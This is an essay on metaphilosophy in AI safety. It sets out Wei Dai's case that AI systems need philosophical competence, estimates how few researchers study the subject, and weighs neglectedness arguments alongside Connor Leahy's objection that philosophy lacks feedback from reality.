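# Why metaphilosophy attracts so few AI safety researchers

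## What metaphilosophy is, and how few AI safety researchers study it

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how philosophical reasoning works and what makes an answer to a philosophical question good. It relates to philosophy roughly as the philosophy of science relates to science. Academic philosophers have long written about it, and the journal *Metaphilosophy* has existed since 1970. The subject also comes up in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for his work in cryptography, has argued since 2010 that advanced AI will probably go badly unless people understand philosophical reasoning well enough to trust machines with it. Almost nobody in the field works on this, and those who have considered why disagree.

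### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, illustrates the difficulty. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what you will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

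The argument for taking one box is based on expected value. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take one box get $1,000,000 × *p* on average, while people who take both get $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). One box does better whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance. The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place. Nothing you do now can change what the opaque box holds, and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The two sides disagree about whether to value a choice for what it indicates about the world or only for what it causes. Philosophers are still split after more than fifty years, according to surveys of the profession.

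An experiment wouldn't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. If a team built a good predictor and ran a thousand trials, the one-boxers would go home with about a million dollars each and the two-boxers with about a thousand, as both camps already expect. The two-boxers would still say that the predictor rewarded people for being disposed to choose badly, and that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, also observes that such questions don't depend on experiments, and is hopeful that AI systems might therefore get through them quickly. Their answers could still be wrong.

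Which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem is a question in decision theory, while what could settle the dispute about it is a question in metaphilosophy. Possible answers include the winnings, a principle that seems undeniable, intuitions about similar cases, and the fit with everything else we believe. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Mathematicians can end a debate by producing a proof, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing flaws in it. Dai suggests that in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument that is always enough. He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that may keep revising its output and counts as having solved a problem once it stops. An onlooker never knows whether the latest revision was the last, so if the comparison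 holds, philosophers could already have the right answer to Newcomb's problem and be unable to tell.

### The question for AI

Academic metaphilosophers argue, for instance, about whether philosophy makes progress and whether philosophers' failure to agree is an embarrassment. In AI safety, the practical concern is how to build AI philosophical competence, meaning an AI system's ability to reason well about philosophical questions, including ones on which humans disagree or have no view. That ability is hard to test where humans have no agreed answer. An examiner can mark a model's summary of Nozick's paper on Newcomb's problem, but has no answer key for whether to take one box or two. Bentham's Bulldog places current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. That ranking is one reader's impression of how well the models argue, and a model that argues well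 can still reach the wrong view.

An AI system might acquire this competence without anyone understanding how it works, much as people have, but Dai would like us to understand it too. In the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he says that solving metaphilosophy would mean understanding, at least as well as we now understand mathematics or science, what we do or should do when we do philosophy. A commenter had proposed the more modest approach of building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, checking them against human reasoning and one another, and acting on answers that are acceptable under most of the models. Dai replied that all the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would think to test. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he sets a still higher standard, an account of the right way to deliberate about values that is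 so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Hardly anything outside mathematics has met that standard, and a reader could accept that the problem matters while doubting that a solution has to meet it.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai first made the case for this work in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). He argued that to create "Friendly AI", the term then used for AI whose goals are good for humanity, researchers would have to either solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or work out what philosophy is and how to program a machine to do it, and that they would have to do so within decades. He was not optimistic about either approach, but thought the second was slightly easier, or at least less explored. He wrote that the number of people who had thought seriously about it was "probably tiny", so there might be easy discoveries to make.

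In the same post he raises the puzzle of why humans can make philosophical progress, which bears on whether anyone needs to do the work at all. Humans have made some progress, going from having no concept of probability to expected value, then to a general rule for revising beliefs given evidence (Bayesian updating), and then to doubts about whether that rule is always right. It is hard to see how this ability helped foragers or farmers. One can also describe highly intelligent minds that lack it, such as a program that starts from a fixed assignment of probabilities, updates it as evidence comes in and picks the action with the highest expected value. This program could never conclude that the starting assignment was a mistake, because it can revise its probabilities only by updating from that assignment.

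Dai offers three possible explanations for why humans can do philosophy. Nearly all possible minds may be able to do it, with the program just described a rare exception; evolution may have produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else; or the ability may be rare and humans were lucky. If the first is right, capable AI systems will probably be good at philosophy without special effort, and if the third is right, they probably won't. Dai said he was not sure how to tell which is true. Bentham's Bulldog relies on the second and supposes that whatever makes a system generally intelligent may also give it philosophical ability, but could "see things going either way". Much of the disagreement about the value of metaphilosophy stems from uncertainty about which explanation is right.

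In 2019 Dai stated the worry more generally. He writes in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would likely cause waste on an astronomical scale if it were guided by wrong philosophical ideas. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a companion post from the same month, he goes through the ways the arrival of advanced AI might turn out well and argues that the difficulty of philosophy is a problem for all of them.

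People could solve the important philosophical problems beforehand and program in the answers, but humanity has worked on some of those problems for thousands of years without solving them. They could solve metaphilosophy, which hardly anyone has begun to do. Or they could train an AI system on the work of human philosophers and let it continue in the same way. Dai examines this third route most closely in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. He divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and changing how one does both in response to past arguments. He thought machine learning might capture how philosophers evaluate arguments, but that there was too little training data to capture how they propose them, and that changing one's methods depends on a state of mind that no written record contains. If developers kept only the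 evaluator and searched for whatever arguments it scored highest, he saw no reason to be confident that the results would stay sound in the long run. He wrote this before language models could produce passable philosophical essays, so his point about proposing arguments looks weaker now, though his point about the hidden state of mind has held up better.

Humanity could also halt technological progress once it has advanced AI, before doing anything irreversible, and take as long as it needs over philosophy. This would require worldwide agreement, or one party strong enough to impose a halt on everyone else. Finally, AI systems could remain obedient and leave philosophy to their users, some of whom will care about getting it right. Those users would have to keep their judgement among very persuasive machines. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that protecting people against persuasion and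 manipulation by AI may itself require a solution to metaphilosophy, which he thinks could take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields.

All of the routes remain open, but Dai claims that each has an additional way to fail, so success is harder than it looks to someone who thinks only about intent alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its users or developers want.

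The premise most open to attack is that a good future requires answers to many hard philosophical questions. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argues that ordinary decent humanist values are good enough, and that much of the danger of truly terrible futures comes from people who want to maximise some theory of the good. The objection has some force. A civilisation that aimed only at "good enough" would have less use for a finished ethics and would be less likely to stake everything on a mistaken one, though whether to aim at "good enough" is also a philosophical question.

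### An error that obedience would not catch

Suppose an AI system works out how to scan a human brain and run a working copy of it on a computer, but the scan destroys the brain. Many old and ill people ask the system to copy them because they want to escape death. The system is intent-aligned and superb at engineering. Its users believe that a mind is a pattern of information processing, so whatever runs the pattern has the experiences and is the same person. Philosophers are divided over views like this. The system has no better view of its own, and its developers trained it to carry out people's wishes, so it makes the copies without technical errors.

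If the users are wrong to think they will live on as copies, all of them die, and the copies may not be conscious. From outside, this would look exactly the same as survival. The copy has the right memories and makes the same jokes. When relatives ask how it feels, it says it feels fine, because it runs the same processes as the original, which would have said the same. These reports encourage healthy people to follow the sick, and each year fewer people remain who could reconsider. Better engineering would make this worse, because more exact copies would reassure more people.

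A careful society would go slowly, wait for a scan that leaves the brain intact, or make sure that a large part of the population abstains, provided it saw that the question was open. Seeing this is part of philosophical competence. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai remarks that humans can sometimes notice when a situation lies outside anything they have learned to handle, and feel confused, whereas a machine-learning system tends to extrapolate more or less at random. A system with some of this human ability would have told its users that their request rested on a disputed theory of personal identity. An intent-aligned system might also do so if it understood that its users would want to know, but it would first have to recognise that the dispute was unresolved.

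The case is extreme and needs technology that nobody has, but more immediate questions share its structure. Dai thinks that solving AI welfare, the problem of whether and how AI systems can be harmed, may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. People will make large numbers of these systems whether or not they have that understanding.

### How Dai came to ask why he was alone

Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, published on 1 September 2023, gives a short history of his interests. He discovered science at about ten and the philosophy of science at fifteen. At twenty he took up probability theory, because Bayesian probability seemed to explain elegantly how science works. It also led to puzzles about what people should believe if they might be copied or might forget, which he and others made some progress on but didn't solve. At twenty-five he moved on to decision theory,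 which he saw as the source of probability and as something that might matter a great deal for AI. That proved hard too, and at thirty-five he asked where decision theory comes from. The answer seemed to be philosophers trying to do philosophy.

Each of the four steps from science to metaphilosophy seemed to Dai the obvious next one. Looking back, he guesses that at each step, roughly 90 to 99 percent of the people who had come that far did not continue. These are impressions, but taken literally they would leave between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million of the people who started. Dai found it odd that so few people study metaphilosophy when every line of inquiry seemed to lead to it, but his own estimates imply that very few would.

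By about forty-five he was not making much progress alone, and he began to ask why there was "virtually nobody else interested", even as other parts of AI safety gained money and talent. He granted that the problem might be intractable. That could explain why people did not work on it, but not so easily why they did not mention it, since one more reason to expect the AI transition to go badly is worth warning about even if nobody knows what to do. He had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk that he could find, and nobody had brought it up. He did know four people in AI safety, whom he does not name, who had their own reasons for putting their effort elsewhere.

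Dai, who was the subject's best-known advocate at the time, also considered using his fame in cryptography to change this, or paying for a prize or grant programme himself. He was inclined to do neither, partly out of inertia and uncertainty about the return, and partly because he feared that paying to promote an idea would suggest that it could not attract attention on its merits.

### The headcounts

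Dai's "virtually nobody" is an insider's impression rather than a count. The most detailed recent count of AI safety as a whole is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. His total for 2022 was 400. His largest categories of technical organisations are interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models), the safety of language models, and a miscellaneous group that mostly does other empirical research.

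McAleese has no category for metaphilosophy. The nearest is agent foundations, theoretical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making that is meant to support AI alignment. He lists three active organisations in that category, with eight people in total, and marks a fourth, the ten-person group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as closed in 2024. His table has a row each for Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, who work alone, but none for Dai.

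McAleese says these figures are rough. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. A reader noticed that his revisions of past years always went upward and inferred that the true current technical figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher, between 900 and 1,200. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese estimated 30.

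The definition of safety work makes a larger difference. For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (reprinted by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), the journalist Olson (2026) asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees. McAleese counts 85 technical researchers at the first three companies and does not list xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn and other public pages, and included people with generic job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and people paid for reporting flaws through bug bounty schemes. It also counted work on security and on users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the result too low but declined to supply a better one. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*,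 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a still broader definition and estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI.

Metaphilosophy's share of researchers is tiny whichever total one uses. Ten full-time researchers would be under one percent of even McAleese's 1,100, and little evidence suggests there are as many as ten. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a November 2023 catalogue of research agendas, linked to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, as did its appendices. The people who map the field therefore knew of the subject, but the links don't show how many people were studying it. Some people other than Dai have written about it. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay on the website of the research group AI Impacts, defines philosophy much as he does, as the study of confusing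 questions, and argues that human-level AI systems would be capable of it. Forethought, a small research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, published the piece by Bentham's Bulldog and has also interviewed Dai, in *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, on whether metaphilosophy has to come before we can trust AI systems with questions about the long-run future.

A reasonable guess from traces like these is that between one and a dozen people in AI safety spend a substantial part of their working time on metaphilosophy. The number depends on who is counted. Someone who designs tests of how well language models handle philosophical arguments is working on AI philosophical competence, but may never ask what makes a philosophical argument good. Including such people could push the total above a dozen. But Dai may not have been exaggerating if the count is limited to people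 seeking the kind of understanding he described in 2019, on a level with our understanding of mathematics.

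## What a small number of researchers can tell us about a problem's value

The neglect of metaphilosophy may need no special explanation. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspects Dai of base-rate neglect, the mistake of puzzling over a case without asking how common such cases are. Most framings that one person proposes without institutional backing get little uptake, the commenter writes, and metaphilosophy in AI safety has mostly been one person's framing.

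That is a good answer to Dai's surprise, but it doesn't count against metaphilosophy. If the ideas of lone individuals usually fail to spread whether they are good or bad, the failure of this one is weak evidence about its quality. Anyone who uses this base rate to explain the small number of researchers can't also cite that number as grounds for dismissing the subject. The base rate also accounts better for the absence of the many people who have never come across the idea than for that of the commenters who had read the argument, wrote that they cared about the problem, and worked on something else.

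Other commenters attribute the neglect to the kind of person the subject needs. One thinks very few people have the temperament for it, and that those few then decide another topic offers a better combination of importance, neglectedness, tractability and personal fit. On this view, temperament keeps most people away before they have judged what the work is worth, so we can learn about its value only from the decisions of the few who remain. Another commenter describes a series of stages at which people stop before reaching metaphilosophy. Many people in AI safety know little even of basic game theory. Those who do often find thought experiments about particular decision theories interesting enough to argue about forever. Most people who accept something like updateless decision theory, which grew out of Dai's own ideas, never wonder what mental processes led its inventors to it.

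Dai estimates that he lost 90 to 99 percent of his fellow travellers at each step, which is consistent with this. At 90 percent, ten of every 10,000 people who start with science reach decision theory, and one of those ten goes on to metaphilosophy. The remaining 9,990 leave before metaphilosophy comes up, so only nine people could have considered it and turned it down.

One commenter doubts that people who take Dai's path are rare, and guesses that a few hundred a year take roughly that path and become graduate students in philosophy, as the commenter did. In the commenter's account, they pursue more and more basic questions until they decide they will never answer them all, then settle for good publications in some sub-field. If so, AI safety has few of these people because they work in universities, which may have little to do with what they could contribute.

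### What counts as metaphilosophy

Researchers may also be doing this work under other names. A commenter on Dai's post argues that his line of thought comes naturally only to people who believe that superhuman AI is coming, that whether it turns out well depends on its design, and that the inclinations of the first such systems will set the rules for civilisation afterwards. Few people have ever believed all three. Even those who do might describe what the AI has to get right as metacognition or concept formation rather than "philosophical" thinking, since many of them look down on academic philosophy. The commenter's example is the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also looked for the foundations of thought but found them in data compression, and who told philosophers in a 2012 paper to catch up with computer science.

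Another commenter says their work on how people change their basic concepts feels like metaphilosophy, but is wary of the label. They would rather collect interesting questions first and see later whether they belong together. A third calls the concept "hopelessly broad", because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem reaches it by definition. If so, Dai's remark that all roads lead to metaphilosophy is true but uninformative.

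In an online discussion in 2026, two participants disagreed about whether Forethought works on metaphilosophy. One said it was more or less doing so as part of its work on AI macrostrategy (the large strategic questions that advanced AI raises). The other didn't think this was what Dai meant by the word.

Dai's 2023 reply to a commenter helps to settle what counts as metaphilosophy. The commenter had suggested treating philosophy as a social process that a good enough theory of psychology and society would explain. Dai answered that he mainly wanted to know how philosophical reasoning ought to work, much as decision theory studies how people should decide rather than how they do. He thinks humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy, so describing their habits would not be enough. By this standard, an essay that argues carefully about how to share power in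 a world with advanced AI is philosophy but not metaphilosophy, because it uses philosophical reasoning without examining it. Forethought's interview with Dai comes closer to metaphilosophy, because it discusses whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers or only requires well-designed institutions. A strict count would therefore include little of Forethought's research, and a generous one would include a fair amount.

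### The value of one more researcher

In a field this small, adding or removing a few people makes a large difference to the estimated value of the next one. Effective altruists usually estimate that value from a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving created this framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contains a version with exact definitions:

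- Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is the good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability, which it calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra person.

When we multiply the three, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra person, which is the marginal value of a researcher. If *n* people already work on a problem, one more increases the workforce by a fraction 1/*n*, so

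marginal value ≈ importance × tractability ÷ *n*

This is true by definition for any problem at its present size. To compare a small field with a large one, we also have to assume that tractability stays about the same as a field grows, so that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem (logarithmic returns).

When nobody knows how hard a problem is, there is reason to expect diminishing returns from work on it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, gives as examples an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics and a concrete description of our values. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a simple model in which people solve a problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, *D*, on it. If we don't know even the order of magnitude of *D*, it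 seems as likely to lie between 10 and 20 researcher-years as between 100 and 200, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt therefore argues that the expected benefits *B* of spending resources *R* often follow *B* = *k* log *R* + a constant. The benefit of a little more effort is the slope of that curve, *k*/*R*, which is why the number of people already working on the problem appears in the denominator.

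Suppose two fields, one with 5 researchers and one with 500, work on equally important problems, and doubling the effort would solve 10 percent of either. A sixth researcher in the small field adds log₂(6/5), or about 0.26 of a doubling, and can expect to solve 2.6 percent of the problem. The 501st researcher in the large field adds about 0.0029 of a doubling and can expect to solve 0.029 percent, so the sixth researcher solves about 90 times as much. (The formula above gives 100 because it treats one person as a very small addition, which isn't quite right in a field of 5.) The next researcher would therefore do more good in the small field unless its importance times tractability is at least about 90 times lower.

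Tractability could differ by that much. On 80,000 Hours' scale, doubling the effort would completely solve the most tractable problems and solve 0.01 percent of the least tractable. But if a problem were 100 times less tractable than the two in the example, doubling the effort would solve only 0.1 percent of it, and ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, would solve only 1 percent. Problems that hard are usually either impossible or, like teleportation, ones that nobody knows how to begin. Some people suspect that metaphilosophy is one of them.

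Dai hoped for easy discoveries in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, but his slow progress in the decade or so afterward doesn't establish that the problem is hard. Suppose each doubling of total effort had a 10 percent chance of producing a solution. Going from one researcher-year to ten would add 3.3 doublings, with about a one in three chance of success. Failure at those odds would be mild evidence that the problem is hard.

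*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. The formula is least reliable for very small fields. At *n* = 0 it makes the first researcher on any problem infinitely valuable, even if the problem is trivial. A philosopher working alone also has nobody to point out mistakes, so the second person in a field might add more than the first. 80,000 Hours allows that very small areas may have increasing returns, but is unsure, because the first people in an area also find out whether it is worth anyone else's time. For these reasons, the hundredfold advantage of a field of five is probably an overestimate, though I×T would still have to be a good deal lower to cancel what remains.

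The size of *n* also depends on how metaphilosophy is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that importance and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem. If metaphilosophy covers everything that might help AI systems reason well about philosophy, it is enormously important, but *n* should then include academic philosophers, researchers in agent foundations and many of the people who train language models to reason. If it covers only the search for a full account of good philosophical reasoning, *n* is a handful of people, but the problem is only as important as what that account would add to everyone else's efforts. An advocate who combines the importance of the broad problem with the headcount of the narrow one can unknowingly overstate the marginal value a hundredfold.

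80,000 Hours discusses a similar case in research on ageing. Few scientists work directly on preventing the causes of ageing, yet most of the progress has probably come from biomedical research done for other purposes. The organisation counts only the direct effort and compensates by lowering its estimate of tractability, since others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. It also assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year, which counts as ten full-time staff in its scoring table, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

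We can use the same reasoning to estimate how large a field should be. 80,000 Hours recommends that a community spread its people over several problems. Under logarithmic returns, the community does the most good by dividing them in proportion to each problem's importance times tractability, so that one more person would do equal good on any of them. About 1,100 people work in AI safety, and between one and a dozen of them work on metaphilosophy. That division is right if metaphilosophy makes up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the field's total importance times tractability. A share of 3 percent would justify more than thirty people, so someone can think metaphilosophy is neglected without claiming that it matters as much as interpretability. In the 2026 discussion about Forethought, the participant more sceptical of Dai's programme agreed that the field should do some work on metaphilosophy,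 and objected mainly to how much Dai wanted it to solve.

### When neglect is evidence of low value

So far we have treated I×T as known, but nobody knows how important or tractable metaphilosophy is, and the number of researchers working on it might be evidence about both. If many able people have considered a problem and chosen not to work on it, perhaps they saw a reason to think it unimportant or intractable. 80,000 Hours likewise says that neglect is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons.

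As an invented example, suppose 1,000 problems look like metaphilosophy from outside, of which 300 have high value and 700 have low value. Valuable problems attract more people, so suppose that few researchers work on 30 percent of the high-value problems (90) and 90 percent of the low-value ones (630). Of the 720 problems with few researchers, 90 have high value. Learning that a problem has few researchers therefore lowers the chance that it has high value from 30 percent to 12.5 percent.

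The calculation depends on high-value problems attracting researchers more reliably than low-value ones do. Suppose something keeps researchers away from 90 percent of the problems in both groups. The neglected problems then include 270 of high value and 630 of low value, so the chance that a neglected problem has high value is still 0.3 (270/900). The name of a subject could have this effect. A participant in the 2026 discussion said that many people have a stock image of the "guy who uses the word metaphilosophy" and avoid him. An off-putting name would deter researchers from a subject whether or not it was valuable, so to the extent that the name causes the shortage of researchers, the shortage is not evidence about the value of the work.

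Even in the first case, where neglect is evidence of low value, a neglected problem can still be the better choice for the next researcher. With the same invented numbers, 210 of the valuable problems and 70 of the others have many researchers, so a crowded problem has a 75 percent chance of high value, six times the chance for a neglected one. But if crowded means 500 people and neglected means 5, an extra person adds about 100 times as much to the neglected problem. Assuming that low-value problems are worth nothing and high-value ones are all worth the same, the neglected problem is still about 17 times better as a choice. To cancel that advantage, its chance of high value would have to fall to 0.75 percent.

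A sceptic could reply that researchers choose problems better than this. If they were all well informed and cared only about impact, they would spread out in the proportions described above, and a field of 5 would have one hundredth of the importance times tractability of a field of 500. Headcount would then accurately measure that product, but a new researcher would still do as much good in metaphilosophy as anywhere else. To show that people should stay away, the sceptic has to argue that metaphilosophy already has more than enough researchers, and headcount alone isn't enough evidence for that.

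### A test for the explanations

How neglect should change our estimate of a problem's value depends on why the problem is neglected, so it makes sense to ask of each proposed cause whether it would deter an informed person who cared only about impact. If it would, and the facts are as claimed, the cause is evidence that the work has low value. A cause that would not deter such a person suggests that people are avoiding the work for reasons unrelated to its marginal value or because they have misjudged that value.

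An informed person might avoid metaphilosophy because the work has low importance. If ordinary decency is enough for a good future, a theory of philosophical reasoning adds little, even if it is easy to find. The work's importance also depends partly on what one values. 80,000 Hours points out that a problem can be neglected because most people don't value what solving it would protect, such as the interests of future generations. Someone who cares mainly about the next twenty years could reasonably rank metaphilosophy far lower than someone who cares about the next million, even if both have the facts right.

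Researchers can also avoid a problem because they think it is intractable, even if they agree that it is enormous. Low tractability is a reason not to spend a career on the research, but as Dai has observed, it is a poor reason to keep quiet about the danger.

Bad timing means that the effort would do more good at another time. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes the subject as "important, but not (as) urgent", because they expect everyone to die unless governments regulate AI very soon. Unlike low importance, bad timing can stop being a reason not to work on a problem. Some preparation can also make sense now, such as training a few people who could start quickly if the emergency passed.

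Poor personal fit can be a sound reason for one person to stay away from metaphilosophy, but it is no reason for anybody else to. One of the four people whose views Dai summarises thinks that metaphilosophy is important and too neglected but has a comparative advantage in intent alignment. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. In its scoring, personal fit can make up to a hundredfold difference, as much as the advantage of a field of 5 people over one of 500. If nearly everyone in AI safety were a poor fit for metaphilosophy, we would learn something about whom the field had recruited, but a philosopher who had never applied might still do a great deal of good by working on it.

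People's reasons tend to be mixed. The commenter who calls metaphilosophy too broad and not urgent also says that it lacks good institutions, norms, groups and funding, and that promoting it uses up "weirdness points", the limited patience other people have for one's odd ideas. A lack of funding can deter even a researcher who cares only about impact, because researchers need salaries. But somebody decided not to fund the work, so we should ask whether an informed funder who cared only about impact would also refuse. If not, funders undervalue the work, even though every researcher who stays away is behaving sensibly.

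Concerns about reputation are harder to classify. Someone who avoids metaphilosophy because they might lose a promotion over it clearly fails the test. But the commenter was trying to persuade people outside the field to support strict limits on AI, and a reputation for eccentricity could make that harder and reduce their impact. Still, this is a stronger reason not to discuss metaphilosophy with politicians than not to think about it.

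### Who stays in an empty field

The same caution applies to the people who do work on metaphilosophy, because the few people in a neglected field may be the ones who overrate it most. Suppose 1,000 people honestly estimate the value of working on some problem, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Each joins only if their estimate is more than three standard deviations above the true value. About one person will join, and that person will have overestimated the value by at least that much. They may see nothing wrong with their own reasoning and think the other 999 have missed something obvious.

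Dai's isolation doesn't show whether he overestimates the problem's value or recognized it before everyone else, since his experience would be much the same either way. The likely size of any overestimate depends on how many people seriously considered the question. The highest of 1,000 such estimates is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too high, but the highest of ten is only about 1.5. Most of the people Dai left behind had stopped at science or probability theory and never made an estimate, which suggests that the smaller correction is more accurate. Estimates within one community are also not independent. If a few respected researchers think little of a subject and others take their word for it, a hundred refusals to work on it may reflect only three or four independent judgements.

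The harm from overrating metaphilosophy also depends on what the enthusiast does. If a researcher studies it quietly and the estimate is wrong, the world loses little more than one person's career work; if the estimate is right, the work could do a lot of good. Dai says he is drawn to metaphilosophy partly because studying it seems less likely to make things worse than any other AI topic he could work on, a view he has held since 2012. The potential harm is greater when people act on the argument. The sceptical participant in the 2026 discussion worried that advocates might set themselves an insoluble problem and then use the lack of a solution to justify very costly policies, such as pausing AI development, without showing why the problem needed solving.

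Recruitment can repeat the selection, because the first people to respond when an advocate advertises widely are likely to be those who most overrate the subject among people who hadn't yet heard of it. Dai didn't start a prize partly because he feared attracting people whose thinking was not of the highest calibre. Recruiting such people would increase the number of researchers without providing much independent evidence that the work was worth doing.

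A better check is to ask people who understood the case for metaphilosophy and still decided not to work on it, since they weren't selected for enthusiasm. Their estimates of its value may be too low, because people who underrate a problem are more likely to pass it up. But they can explain their decision, and others can judge their reasons on the merits.

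## No feedback from reality

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, understood the case for metaphilosophy and rejected it. In his comments on Dai's 2023 post, which the Alignment Forum lists in *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, he found the concept hopelessly broad and not urgent. His longest argument, though, is that philosophers lack a feedback loop, meaning a repeated check of ideas against something outside the thinker that can show them to be wrong.

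### Leahy's case

Leahy says he followed a path much like Dai's and then "jumped back down", because the higher levels seemed mostly abstract, confusing nonsense. He thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that they have learned most where feedback was quick and plentiful. He expected building a company to clear up more of his philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation would.

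Dai found this hard to make sense of. In the thread under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he asked which philosophical questions a company would clarify and asked for examples of people who had succeeded this way. Leahy thought it more natural to ask what anyone can make progress on without constant grounding in reality. He argued that harder questions need better feedback. Physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to learn what the world is made of, so he thought people who want to understand the fundamentals of philosophy should do something comparably hard, such as creating institutions, inventing technology or persuading people. He reported that raising money, debating in public and failing a lot had taught him more, even about his own values, than reading and thinking could have in the same time.

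Leahy also thinks good philosophy should make you stronger. He would expect someone who had solved metaphilosophy to be able to invent new forms of science very quickly, win over billionaires and build organisations that last for generations. On this view, we should be suspicious of a philosopher whose ideas never improve anything else they do.

But people can succeed in practice while relying on a false philosophical theory. Suppose a company sells the destructive brain copies described earlier, and its founder believes that her customers survive. The copies recommend the service to friends, and revenue doubles every year. She would see the same results if her customers died, so running the company can teach her about scanning and sales but not about personal identity.

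Leahy's experience therefore only partly answers Dai's question. Acting in the world can show people what they value and how others behave, and Leahy's example of a question that needs feedback is an empirical one: why people do things. But Dai wants to know how philosophical reasoning ought to work, and Leahy doesn't give an example of a company resolving a question of that kind.

### How errors accumulate

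Long chains of reasoning are risky because the chance of an error grows with each step. Suppose each step of an argument is right with probability *r*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the conclusion. An argument of *n* steps is then sound with probability *r*ⁿ. If *r* is 95 percent, a five-step argument is sound about 77 percent of the time, and a 20-step argument only about 36 percent of the time.

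Now suppose the reasoner can test her work after every five steps, and the test exposes any error. She redoes each block of five until it passes, which takes 1.3 attempts on average, so she does about 26 steps of work to complete the 20 and ends with a sound argument. Without a test, extra work helps much less. If she wrote the argument three times from scratch, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one version was sound, but she wouldn't know which.

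Real arguments differ from this model. Philosophers often support a conclusion with several short arguments instead of one long one, and some mistakes don't affect the conclusion. Errors are also correlated. Two philosophers who share a mistaken intuition will accept the same bad step, so their agreement is little evidence that the step is sound. And the model applies to conclusions, whereas Dai's path from science to metaphilosophy was a series of questions, and a question can be worth asking even if the answer to the previous one was wrong.

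Mathematics is an answer to Leahy's challenge to name a field that progresses without constant contact with reality. A proof can run to hundreds of steps without an experiment because other mathematicians can check each step. If checking raises the reliability of each step to 99.99 percent, a 200-step proof has about a 98 percent chance of being correct. Metaphilosophers need a reliable way to check their reasoning, whether or not it involves the outside world.

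### Borrowed rules of thumb

Another commenter on Dai's post suggests that philosophers are indirectly connected to reality. People learn rules of thumb in areas with feedback, such as science and practical life, and apply them to questions about the mind and reasoning, where the rules sometimes work but more often fail. Good philosophers have a good stock of these rules, a sense of when to use them, and some luck. The further they go beyond the areas where people have tested the rules, the larger their errors will be.

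Dai replied that this didn't fit his experience, because he couldn't think of a rule from any field with feedback that had guided his work on probability and decision theory. The best he could suggest was something like "computer science is cool", which is too coarse to explain detailed philosophical reasoning or to help make an AI system good at it.

The commenter then offered the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance of no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. The idea comes from real betting, and philosophers use it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. For Bayesian probability, it is a good answer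 to Dai.

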